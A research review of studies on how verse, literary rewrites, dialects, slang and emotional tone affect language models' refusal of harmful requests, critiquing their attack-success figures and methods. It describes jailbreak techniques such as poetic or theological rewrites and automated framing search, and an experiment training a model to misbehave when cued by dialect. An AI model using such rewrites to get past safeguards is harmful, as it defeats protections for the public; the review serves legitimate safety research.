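In the later study that defines "universal", the team wrote 40 stories that contained harmful requests and asked models to interpret each one. They report an average ASR of 71.3% across 26 models, with individual models ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5 nano, which had resisted all 20 poems, had a rate of 38%. The study again had no plain version of the requests for comparison, and the captions don't make clear whether the average covers all 40 stories or only the ten most effective. A reply could also count as harmful for restating material already in the story.

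The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, by Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), is larger and does have a baseline. It tests 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AILuminate requests in their original wording and in five literary or scholarly forms. The ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and averaged about 55% for the rewrites. The most effective form was archaic theological language, at 64.7%, and the least effective was stream of consciousness, at 36.8%. The other three forms were cyberpunk stories, bureaucratic language and texts for philosophical interpretation.

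These figures combine the effect of style with that of an interpretive task, which all five forms include. Galisai and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to exploit both mismatched generalisation, through the unfamiliar language, and competing objectives, through the task. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the interpretive tasks to ordinary modern prose, or by using the theological language without a task. Until someone does, the results provide little evidence about how models respond to a request simply written in official prose, which is the more useful question for register.

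Five models appear in both the verse study and the benchmark, and their results suggest that a model that resists requests in one literary form may not resist them in others.

| Model | ASR for verse | ASR for the benchmark's five forms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 61.5% |

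The models that did best on verse had the largest increases. The interpretive task, which was the main addition, may be the reason. Stricter marking may also have contributed, because the benchmark's judges had to label uncertain cases as harmful. They applied the same rule to the original requests and found few harmful replies, but an answer about a theological argument is probably harder to label with certainty than a plain refusal.

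Average rates on the rewritten requests still differed widely by developer. Anthropic's models had the lowest average, at 16.7%, while OpenAI's and Qwen's averaged around 42% and several other developers' averaged above 65%. Among individual models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, at 81.0%.

Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had the highest attack success rate of any category across all models, at 57.5%, but the results were especially uneven. DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful replies to 90.7% of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave none. Opus 4.6 did answer 26.3% of the cyber offence requests, so a single model's refusals can hold up against rewriting for some kinds of harm but not others. Anthropic seems to have protected the weapons category very thoroughly across all five forms,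 through training, classifiers or both.

### Which features of verse matter

Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find out what makes verse effective. In their larger test of about 1,200 requests in each form, Qwen3-14B had an ASR of 10.4% for prose and 46.9% for verse. They took 30 pairs from this set for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see what changes. They removed features such as alliteration, rhyme, metre and imagery from poems that had drawn harmful replies, and added the same features to prose requests that the model had refused.

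No single feature was decisive. On average, changing one feature altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, in either direction. Removing rhyme made the model refuse 5 of 30 poems that it had previously answered. Adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful replies, but the researchers found that the cause was a change in wording. They had replaced explicit words with less explicit ones to make the lines rhyme.

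They then tested vocabulary directly by putting the plain harmful terms back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. No other change consistently altered whether the model refused. This agrees with Golchin and Wetter's results for non-verse requests rewritten without triggering words. Verse might avoid refusals largely because poems rarely use the usual names for things.

If so, the lack of poems in safety data may matter less than it seems. A model might refuse a poem that states a harmful aim bluntly but answer a prose request that does not. A developer could then add thousands of blunt poems to the safety data and still leave most of the weakness in place.

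The ablation, which covers 30 pairs and one fairly small model, is too small to settle this. The paper also does not report how many outcomes changed when the researchers restored the harmful vocabulary. The model always chose its most probable next word, so randomness did not cause the changes, but almost any edit can affect whether the model refuses a borderline request. The researchers did not test how often an equally large but irrelevant edit changes the outcome, so it is hard to say whether 16% reflects the poetic features at all.

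Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse gets past refusals by combining many unusual features with milder vocabulary. Their evidence that the features add up is mostly a worked example in which the model kept answering as they removed features, and refused only when almost none were left. By then the request was also much more explicit, so the example is equally consistent with the milder vocabulary causing most of the effect.

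### What attention patterns reveal

The same study looked for differences in how Qwen3-14B processes verse and prose. As a language model writes each word, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. The researchers recorded these weights for the first 50 tokens of every reply. They then averaged them within each combination of three stages of the reply, four groups of layers and six kinds of token, such as punctuation and figurative language, which gave 72 numbers for each request.

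A simple classifier trained on these numbers could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It predicted whether the reply would be harmful with only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse, where guessing would be right about half the time. More complex classifiers did no better on harmfulness. The researchers infer that the model detects verse, but largely separately from whatever leads it to refuse.

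The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because verse and prose are easy to tell apart. The strongest signals came from punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of". Length may have been another clue, since the poems were on average 3.3 times longer than the prose requests. Each set of attention weights adds up to one, so, other things being equal, the average weight per token in a text 3.3 times as long is about 30% as large (1 / 3.3). The researchers averaged the weights to correct for the size of each group of tokens, but that average still tends to fall as the whole request gets longer, so the classifier could have been detecting long requests instead of poems.

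The second result does not show that the model failed to notice the harm. Every request was harmful, so the classifier could only be tested on predicting the model's response, not on detecting harm. Klerings and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, which is a better test of recognition. Attention is also only one part of a model's processing, and the relevant information may be elsewhere. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents poetic style, as others have done for refusal. Shifting the activations along that direction would test more directly whether style affects refusal.

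### Meaning, length and judge error

The comparison between prose and verse is fair only if each poem makes the same request as its original. Bisconti and colleagues say that their instructions to DeepSeek-R1 ruled out making requests more harmful or more effective. The follow-up study, which appears to use the same poems, prints instructions that do not fit this description well, because they also direct the model towards obtaining a harmful answer. Some poems may therefore ask for more than the originals did. The team discarded the fewer than 1% of rewrites that no longer belonged to the original category of harm, but this check would miss a general question about fraud that became a request for detailed help with it, because both are in the same category.

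Imagery could also shift the meaning the other way, by making a request vague. A vague request may deserve a general answer, but a judge might interpret that answer in light of the original request's aim. Either shift would create a difference between prose and verse that has nothing to do with poetic form.

Nobody has tested the effect of length separately. A longer request surrounds the harmful part with more harmless material, which might weaken refusal in prose as well. In one of the follow-up's examples, adding or removing figurative language did not change the outcome, which is slight evidence against length as the main cause. A better test would add harmless description to the prose requests until they were as long as the poems.

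Judge error is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Suppose that the true ASR for verse were the same 8% as for prose, and that the judges caught every harmful reply. To produce a measured rate of 43%, they would have to label a share *f* of the harmless replies as harmful, where

8% + *f* × 92% = 43%.

This gives *f* = 38%, which would be an extraordinarily high error rate. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to verse cannot have been much above 0.6%, because the judges labelled only 0.6% of them as harmful. But outright refusals are easy to label, so the judges could have made more mistakes with models that discussed the poems at length. People also labelled 600 of the study's roughly 60,000 replies. The paper reports that their labels agreed strongly with the judges' labels, but gives no figure.

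The judging has other weaknesses that could affect the size of the gap. A reply could count as harmful for going along with a request, even if it contained nothing an attacker could use. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems. Queiroz criticises this circularity, which makes the results hard to audit. It may also have affected some models more than others. DeepSeek's models had the largest increase, perhaps because they find verse by a related model easier to interpret. But Google's and Qwen's models were not far behind, so this can explain only a small part of the pattern.

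Changes in vocabulary remain the most serious confound, but a fairly simple experiment could control for them. Researchers could write each request in four versions of similar length: explicit prose, milder prose, explicit verse and milder verse. Comparing the two explicit versions would show the effect of verse, and comparing the two prose versions would show the effect of vocabulary. If verse weakened refusal only when the vocabulary was also mild, the effect would depend on the combination. Adding harmless requests in the same four versions would show whether a model had simply learned to refuse poems.

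### Replication and newer models

Queiroz noted in December 2025 that the findings on verse lacked independent replication. The later studies of literary forms do not provide it, because they come from the same lab and share many of its methods, including the use of judges that are also being tested. The lab does not release the harmful stories but considers researchers' requests for access. This precaution is reasonable but makes it harder for others to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

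The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* provides some evidence about later models, although newer ones have since replaced them. The ASR for original AILuminate requests was 3.84%, less than half the rate in the verse study, despite the stricter marking. The two studies tested different models and may not have used exactly the same requests, but the lower rate is consistent with models getting better at refusing plainly worded harmful requests. There is less sign of a similar improvement for literary forms. Google's Gemini 3 and 3.1 models had ASRs between 73% and 81% on the rewrites.

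Qwen's results are more encouraging. The four models from its 3.5 and 3.6 series had rates between 29% and 41%, compared with 64% for the earlier Qwen3 Max. This suggests a developer can substantially reduce the weakness from one generation to the next, though the rates might also have dropped because the newer models refuse unusual requests of every kind more often. The benchmark's five forms did not include verse, so it is unclear whether the newer Qwen models would also do better on the poems that their predecessors often answered.

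## Separating language variety from framing

A harmful request rewritten as a theological argument differs from the original in both its language and its framing, the purpose or setting the writer gives it. Both can also change at once when researchers test dialects, historical forms of a language or separate languages, all of which linguists call varieties. Language and framing can vary independently, since someone can ask in Cantonese or English why bread goes stale and present the question as homework in either. If a model refuses a plain harmful request in English but answers a framed one in Cantonese, the language, the framing or the combination could be responsible. An ablation that changes the language and the framing one at a time can separate these explanations.

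### Studies that change both at once

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) sent 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and in four West African languages. The refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in the others, and Faruna concludes that language was the main cause. But the English requests were blunt, while the versions in the other languages used framings familiar to their speakers. The program that counted refusals also looked mainly for English phrases, so it could mistake a refusal in Yoruba for compliance.

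A much larger study has a similar problem. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 879 harmful requests in English and Bengali. The attack success rate, counting partly harmful replies, was 63.3% for formal Bengali and 45.8% for colloquial Bengali mixed with English. Islam and colleagues attribute the gap to register, but the formal requests were framed as journalism and the colloquial ones as appeals for help. The team read 200 of the partly or fully harmful replies to the formal requests and found that 194 were written as news articles, which suggests that the models were responding to the journalistic task.

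The result also depends on what counts as harmful. Fully harmful replies made up 13.5% of replies to formal Bengali requests, 7.7% for colloquial Bengali and 18.7% for English, so by this measure formal Bengali was safer than English. Framing also doesn't always have a large effect, since adding an institutional framing to the English requests raised the broader attack success rate by only 2.9 points. To measure the effect of register, researchers would need to test formal Bengali without the journalistic framing or add that framing to the colloquial requests.

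### An ablation in three Chinese varieties

An earlier 2026 study reported that models often failed to refuse harmful requests when researchers combined classical Chinese with automated prompt search. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, investigated which part of the combination mattered. Classical Chinese is a literary language that people no longer speak. Xu added Shanghainese and Cantonese, which have millions of speakers but appear less often in writing than Standard Mandarin.

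Xu tested 50 requests from AdvBench on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner under six conditions for each of three varieties, for a total of 1,800 evaluations. In three of the conditions, the model received a plain request once, in English, Standard Mandarin or the variety. In the other three, a program searched for a framing that worked, with up to 25 attempts per request. One of these used Standard Mandarin, and the other two used the variety, one with a limited set of search options and one with the full set.

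The English and Mandarin conditions were repeated for each variety, so every row of the table covers 300 evaluations. Where the three sets of results differed, the table gives the range.

| Condition | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Successes out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0–2% | 2% | 5 |
| Plain Standard Mandarin | 2–6% | 2% | 8 |
| Plain variety | 2% | 0–8% | 9 |
| Variety, limited search | 100% | 100% | 300 |
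| Standard Mandarin, limited search | 100% | 98–100% | 299 |
| Variety, full search | 100% | 100% | 300 |

Translating a request into one of the three varieties alone defeated refusal only 3% of the time. The search worked almost every time in Standard Mandarin, so an unfamiliar variety was not necessary. Xu also replaced the culturally specific framings with neutral ones and ran the search in English, Mandarin and a Chinese register. All 50 requests succeeded in each of these on both models.

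The highest rate for a plain variety was 8%, for classical Chinese on DeepSeek-Reasoner. That is four requests out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. GPT-4o's results for plain Mandarin ranged from 2% to 6% across three runs of the same condition, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

The plain results are mildly encouraging about refusal training. Both models' safety data probably contain little classical Chinese or Shanghainese, yet the models rarely answered harmful requests in either. But AdvBench requests tend to state their harmful aim very openly, as Golchin and Wetter found, and their translations usually do too. Refusal might carry over less well to requests whose harm is harder to spot.

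### Attempts, search and framing

The plain requests had one attempt each, while the search had up to 25. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates counted in these two ways measure different things and should not be compared directly. One of their examples is an older model, Llama 2 7B. Sampling up to 50 replies to each unmodified request, with a setting that made the replies more random, produced a success rate of 83%.

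Across all of Xu's plain conditions, the success rate was about 2.4%. At that rate, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed about 46% of the time (1 − 0.976²⁵), so repetition could matter a great deal, but the search usually needed few attempts. With the neutral framings in English, GPT-4o gave a successful reply after an average of 1.24 attempts, or 62 attempts for 50 requests. Every request needed at least one attempt, so at most 12 requests needed more than one, and at least 38 (76%) succeeded the first time. Plain English requests to GPT-4o, also with one attempt, succeeded at most 2% of the time, and extra attempts cannot explain a difference that large.

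The same figures suggest that the framings accounted for most of the success and that the search added little. Xu's main experiment can't confirm this, because the plain conditions had neither framings nor search. Xu has started a comparison in which the program draws framings without learning from earlier failures, but has finished only the part for classical Chinese on GPT-4o, where all 33 requests succeeded within 25 attempts. It is therefore safer to attribute the main result to framing and search together.

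### What a ceiling can hide

Success rates were at or near 100% in every search condition, so the experiment could not detect any additional effect of the variety there. It had a similar problem where the models refused nearly everything. A variety might still change the outcome for requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), for instance, GPT-4o complied with 30% of the original requests, and uncommon dialects added 14 percentage points, compared with 60 to 65 for persuasive framings. A dialect can therefore contribute to a failure without being necessary or sufficient for it.

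The number of attempts gives a finer measure than the success rate. On GPT-4o, the full search took an average of 2.56 attempts in classical Chinese, 3.54 in Shanghainese and 5.14 in Cantonese. Cantonese also took the most attempts on DeepSeek-Reasoner, with an average of 5.84. Xu concludes that the variety affects how quickly the search succeeds, and suggests that Cantonese may be harder to exploit because more of it is online. But each variety had its own set of cultural framings, and some framings may have been less effective than others. With neutral framings, the averages for English, Mandarin and the Chinese register were all between 1.24 and 1.54, and their order was not consistent across the two models.

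### How harmful the replies were

GPT-4o judged the replies, including its own, on a scale from 0 to 5. Xu multiplied this rating by 20, added 20 points for replies that passed a keyword check, and counted a total of 80 or more as a success. A reply rated 3 therefore counted as a success if it passed the keyword check.

Xu had a second model, Qwen-Max, judge 303 of the replies, about half of them from the search conditions. Without the bonus, only about 5% of the 303 replies counted as successful under GPT-4o's ratings, compared with about 45% under Qwen-Max's. Even if all the replies that succeeded under GPT-4o's ratings came from the search conditions, the success rate there would be only about 10%, instead of 100%.

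With the bonus, Qwen-Max's success rate was 88.8% with the search and 2.0% without it. The two judges also ranked the replies similarly, so the contrast between framed and plain requests is fairly reliable. It is much less certain that the framed requests produced full and specific harmful answers. Most of the successful replies from GPT-4o scored exactly 80, and the search stopped as soon as a reply reached that score, so a longer search might have found more harmful ones.

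### Machine-written dialect and the choice of models

DeepSeek-Chat wrote the requests in all three varieties, and Xu did not have native speakers check them. A model asked for Shanghainese might produce Mandarin with a few local words, which would be closer to the safety data than what a Shanghainese speaker would write. In that case, the plain results would underestimate the effect of the real dialect.

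Models' knowledge of Chinese varieties is uneven. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with multiple-choice questions about regional expressions. The models averaged 58.1% on the questions for mainland China but 39.4% on those for Hong Kong, which were largely in Cantonese. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80.8% on the Hong Kong questions, close to the human score of 81.5%, so a related model may write reasonable Cantonese, though understanding an expression is easier than using it naturally. The test did not cover Shanghainese.

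Translation could also have affected the scores. DeepSeek-Chat translated replies into English before the judge scored them, going through Mandarin first for Shanghainese and Cantonese, and some harmful detail may have been lost. The scale also gave a zero to both refusals and off-topic replies, so a low success rate for a plain variety could partly reflect requests that the model misunderstood.

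The result may not apply to languages less similar to those that dominate training. All three varieties share a writing system and much of their vocabulary with Mandarin, which has an enormous amount of text online. In Yong and colleagues' study, simply translating requests into Zulu often got past GPT-4's refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models refused unsafe requests less often in ten African languages than when the requests were translated into English. Some of the replies that weren't refusals may have been confused, but the lower refusal rate is still a reason not to extend Xu's conclusion to every language.

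GPT-4o, one of the two models Xu tested, is also several generations old. Newer models may resist the framings better. That would lower the success rate from its ceiling and make it easier to see whether the language variety has an effect of its own.

### Archaic English and other claims about varieties

Xu recommends that anyone who reports a jailbreak in a dialect also test the same framing in the standard language. Without that comparison, a failure that occurs in any language can look like a weakness in one dialect. The distinction also matters for defence, because a filter that blocked Shanghainese would miss the same framing in Mandarin and would stop Shanghainese speakers from asking ordinary questions.

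Claims about archaic English need the same comparison, but no published study appears to have tested harmful requests in archaic English while keeping the framing constant. Galisai and colleagues' archaic theological rewrites always came with an interpretive task. The closest test may be in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), which includes requests for an answer in Shakespearean English. But those requests are written in modern English, and asking for a style of answer adds to the task. The paper also found that wording about style raised the ASR in nearly all of 36 models, even though it was irrelevant to the harmful aim, so it remains possible that archaic wording has some effect without elaborate framing.

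To separate the effects of language variety and framing, researchers could write the same requests in modern and Early Modern English, with and without the same framing, and allow the same number of attempts for each version. They should include requests that models answer about half the time in modern English, so that the rate can rise or fall. Someone who knows Early Modern English should check the text. *Building UD Cairo for Old English in the Classroom* (2025) describes how a GPT model's translations into Old English, a much earlier form, looked right at first but copied modern word order and contained grammatical mistakes. Early Modern English appears in far more digital text and should be easier for a model to write, but imitation Shakespeare could still be mostly modern English with a few uses of "thou" and "doth".

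## Slang, tone and dialect in requests

Many people use slang, misspell words, sound worried or write in a dialect when they ask a chatbot for help, whereas very few write in classical Chinese. If these habits affect whether a model refuses, it will make errors in ordinary use as well as under attack. Researchers have tested harmful requests written in slang or in different tones, but most of their work on English dialects uses harmless text.

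### Slang, dialects and misspellings

*SORRY-Bench* remains one of the broadest tests, although newer models have replaced the ones it covered. It has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all worded as instructions. It also rewrites the whole set in 20 ways and tests these versions on eight models. The table gives the share of the original requests that each model complied with, and the change in that share, in percentage points, for four of the rewrites.

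| Model | Original | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Misspellings | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +14 | +5 | +19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +3 | +6 | 0 | +15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +3 | +8 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +10 | +1 | +10 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −4 | +12 | +17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −1 | −2 | +13 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | 0 | +2 | +16 |
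| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +12 | +1 | +8 |

The average change was about 1 percentage point for slang, 3 for misspellings and 5 for uncommon dialects. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, because each model answered each request only once. For two independent rates near 30%, each measured on 440 requests, the margin of error on the difference is about six points. The margin here is probably a little narrower, since the rewrites cover the same subjects as the originals. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B still complied clearly more often when requests used slang or dialect, while Mistral 7B complied clearly less often when they used slang.

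How well each model understood the slang may explain some of this. The benchmark counts any reply without substantial help as a refusal, so a small model that misread the slang would look safer. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model probably understood the rewrites better, so they had more chance to comply. Eight models are too few to confirm the pattern, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's changes were small in both cases.

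Technical terms had a larger and much more consistent effect, raising compliance in all eight models. Specialist vocabulary belongs to professional registers, so this is some evidence that a formal register can weaken refusal more than an informal manner does. The cause may instead be the loss of blunt everyday words, as in Golchin and Wetter's rewrites, because the experiment does not separate that from formality.

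The benchmark also shows how much such effects depend on the models and requests. Rephrasing the instructions as questions lowered compliance in six of the eight models, by up to 13 points, but weakened refusal in Klerings and colleagues' study of grammar.

The rates do not measure serious harm directly, because the 44 categories include legal advice, which most models gave freely, and adult topics, which OpenAI's published policy allowed GPT-4o to discuss. The benchmark also treats "uncommon dialects" as a single category, so it gives no separate rate for AAE or any other dialect.

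### Emotional and social tone

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested 11 tones on 16 models, including several sizes of Llama and Qwen, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4. They sampled 512 harmful prompts from three public collections and rewrote each in every tone, once with a fixed template and once with GPT-4.1, which could adapt the wording to the request. GPT-4.1 also judged the replies.

They report that tone raised the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 57 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with GPT-4.1's rewrites. Larger models were affected too, with Llama 3.3 70B rising from 10.5% to 63.0%. But their results for individual tones are far lower. The first row of the next table shows the 16 models' average ASR for the original prompts.

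| Tone | MultiJail | JailbreakHub | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4.9% | 32.1% | 10.4% |
| Curious | 6.9% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Fearful | 6.9% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| Compassionate | 6.7% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Sad | 5.2% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| Polite | 4.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Flattering | 5.1% | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Desperate | 4.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% |
| Angry | 3.9% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| Threatening | 3.2% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
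| Scolding | 2.6% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's rewrites had an average attack success rate of 36% across the models, but no single tone exceeded 14%. An average over tones can't exceed the rate for the highest tone, so the headline rates probably count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions worked, whereas the original wording had only one version.

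Having eleven tries at each request could account for the whole increase. The average rate for a single tone on HarmBench was about 7.4%. If the versions succeeded independently, at least one of eleven would work about 57% of the time (1 − 0.926¹¹), well above the observed 36%. Panda and Rai used settings that make a model give its most probable reply, so repeating the original prompt would have added little. Eleven neutral paraphrases of each request would have been a fairer comparison.

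The JailbreakHub figures raise another doubt, because every tone has a rate well below half that of the original wording. Either the rewriting removed something that had made those prompts effective, or the two sets of figures were calculated on different bases. The order of the tones is therefore more reliable than the differences between their rates and the original's. In all three collections, curious and fearful requests had the highest rates or close to it, and threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive requests had the lowest.

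This order makes sense if the models use tone to infer a person's purpose. Someone who sounds afraid of a poison may want to avoid it, while someone who sounds threatening may want to use it. Emotional tone is therefore partly a framing of the request, so a model that responds to it is not necessarily reacting to surface form.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 restate each request neutrally before the model saw it. This cut Llama 3.3 70B's ASR on HarmBench from 63.0% to 14.0%, which they take as evidence that tone had caused the failures. On JailbreakHub, however, the restated prompts had an ASR of 14.6%, compared with 59.6% for the original prompts, which had no added tone. JailbreakHub contains jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and the restatement probably removed some of their jailbreak wording along with the tone. Restatement works as a defence in these tests, but the results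 don't show how much of the effect comes from removing tone.

### The "dialect jailbreak"

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that African American English and Singlish reduced refusals to near zero, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". The experiment did not test harmful requests, so it does not show that writing in a dialect gets people harmful help they would otherwise be refused, although the name suggests this.

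Haq and Saldías gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. A typical opening breaks off partway through a statement about criticism of anarchism. In three of the six conditions, the user stated an identity and a job in sales. In the other three, the user stated no identity and gave the instruction in plain standard English, African American English (AAE) or Singlish. Qwen never refused, so the table covers only Gemma, with 2,201 prompts per condition.

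| Condition | Counted as refusals | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain standard English | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE instruction | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish instruction | 0.8% | 2 |
| "White" stated | 20.7% | 15 |
| "Black" stated | 28.9% | 7 |
| "Singaporean" stated | 18.8% | 6 |

The large difference in refusals was between stating an identity and not stating one. The African American English instruction produced 19 more refusals than plain standard English, a difference that could be due to chance. Singlish reduced refusals by nearly four points, but the refusal rate was already low with the plain instruction.

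One of the paper's main estimates obscures this. Its statistical model groups plain English with the two dialects under the label "implicit" and gives that group an odds ratio of 0.0155, a fall of about 98% in the odds of refusal. Because White is the model's reference identity, this estimate compares plain English without a stated identity to plain English with "White" stated, and involves no dialect.

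Most of these refusals also had little to do with safety. Gemma declined outright in only 38 of 13,206 replies. The other 1,705 replies counted as refusals, about 98% of all refusals, were mainly requests for clarification, such as asking for the rest of the sentence. Haq and Saldías argue that needless questions burden users and should count as a failure to help. That is reasonable, but asking for a missing half-sentence is not a safeguard that a dialect could bypass.

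Each dialect appeared only in a single instruction, which was reused for every prompt, and the Wikipedia text stayed in standard English. Although there were over two thousand prompts, which is good evidence about that one sentence of Singlish, they provide almost no evidence about Singlish in general. The sentence may simply have explained the task more clearly. The AAE instruction, as printed, contains "hit with a me a quick", which looks more like an editing mistake than a feature of AAE.

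Haq and Saldías also warn that dialect speakers receive less sanitised answers, but the differences they measured are small. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer portrayed its subject negatively. After adjusting for the original Wikipedia text, this probability was about 0.6 percentage points higher for AAE than for plain English, and 1.6 points higher for Singlish. One of their examples, a blunt sentence about a politician's conviction, doesn't support the warning. They attribute it to the dialect prompts, but their table of replies lists it as Qwen's answer in plain English, and Gemma's answer to the Singlish prompt leaves out the case.

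The study is more informative about over-refusal than about jailbreaks, since all of its prompts were harmless. Gemma did not clearly penalise the AAE instruction, but it stalled more often when a user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be White. That comparison changes only one word, so it is much cleaner than the one between stated identity and dialect. The difference in stalling could matter for chatbots that remember personal details between conversations.

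Models sometimes react more to dialect than to stated identity. *Who Speaks Matters* tested four models on classifying hate speech and found that dialect features changed their answers more often than explicit mentions of the speaker's linguistic identity did. Haq and Saldías say that future work should test whether the effect they found extends to malicious requests.

### Harmful requests in Arabic dialects

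Some direct evidence on malicious requests comes from Arabic. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited regional teams to write harmful requests and harmless counterparts in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. The teams wrote prompts for six weeks, and their colleagues then checked them. The full collection has 24,051 prompts.

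The researchers sent seven models 500 harmful prompts, sampled across Arabic varieties and types of harm. The share of replies that GPT-5.2 rated unsafe ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6 Plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.6%, and the Arabic-specialised Fanar v2 had 1.0%. These results show no sign of a general collapse in refusal when people write in Arabic dialects.

The published rates combine all six varieties, so they do not rule out a weakness in one dialect. Modern Standard Arabic makes up 48% of the whole collection and Algerian Arabic only 4%. If the sample had the same proportions, it would contain about 20 Algerian prompts. A model could answer a quarter of those harmfully and add only one percentage point to its overall rate.

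The judge, GPT-5.2, may also have missed many harmful replies. A person relabelled 242 replies and disagreed with the judge on about 54, and the researchers found that it tended to label unsafe replies as safe. If even half of the disagreements were of this kind, the judge missed harm in 11% of the checked replies. It is unclear how the team chose the 242, so that share may not apply to all 3,500 replies, but it is much larger than the average measured rate of 1.7%. Zaghouani and colleagues call their rates conservative, and it is safest to treat them as lower bounds.

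Many of the harmful prompts also seem to have contained obvious signs of harm, as AdvBench's do. A simple classifier based on short sequences of words and letters separated harmful from harmless prompts in the collection with 96% accuracy, although this was easier because four of the seven types of harm had few or no harmless counterparts.

### A small experiment with AAE

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for African American English (AAE). In *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Rana gave the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 a small set of questions, each written in both standard English and AAE. The model answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned the answers were, meaning roughly how far they reflected good intentions. The scores were nearly identical across the two dialects.

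The result is reassuring but limited. The questions were open-ended, such as how to make money quickly, so the model had no reason to refuse most of them. GPT-5.1 wrote the AAE versions, and another model might have behaved differently.

Rana then tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training requests were in standard English, and the model behaved somewhat better in AAE on most of the test questions, though a few showed no such pattern. If bad behaviour learned in one dialect carries over only partly to another, refusal could too, but the experiment did not measure that.

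For the last test, Rana trained the model on about 7,000 medical questions, half in AAE with harmful answers and half in standard English with good ones. Afterwards, the model scored considerably lower on the AAE versions of the test questions, including those unrelated to medicine. A model can therefore learn to make its behaviour depend on dialect if the training data connect the two. Real safety data would not contain such a deliberate pattern, but *Do LLMs Condition Safety Behaviour on Dialect?* shows that AAE is distinct enough for a model of this size to use as a cue.

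### Prejudice that training leaves in place

Stronger evidence that post-training can miss dialect comes from work on racial prejudice. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers. Without mentioning race, the researchers gave language models tweets in African American English and standard English, then measured how likely the models were to describe each writer with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

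Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, use a similar measure, which is simple to write down. For each adjective,

*q* = log P(adjective | dialect version) − log P(adjective | standard version),

where P is the probability that the model gives the adjective, adjusted for its length. Suppose "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one. Then *q* is log 2, or about 0.69, and the positive value means that the model associates the word more with AAE.

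Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models and found strongly negative associations with African American English (AAE) and harsher decisions about its speakers. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used standard English.

To see whether training on human feedback helped, the team compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the prompts on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the models saw only AAE, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Human feedback seems to have improved what the model said about a named group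 but to have had little effect on how it reacted to the way members of that group write.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data, because common human-feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally. This is much like mismatched generalisation in refusal. But GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Both models are also long out of date.

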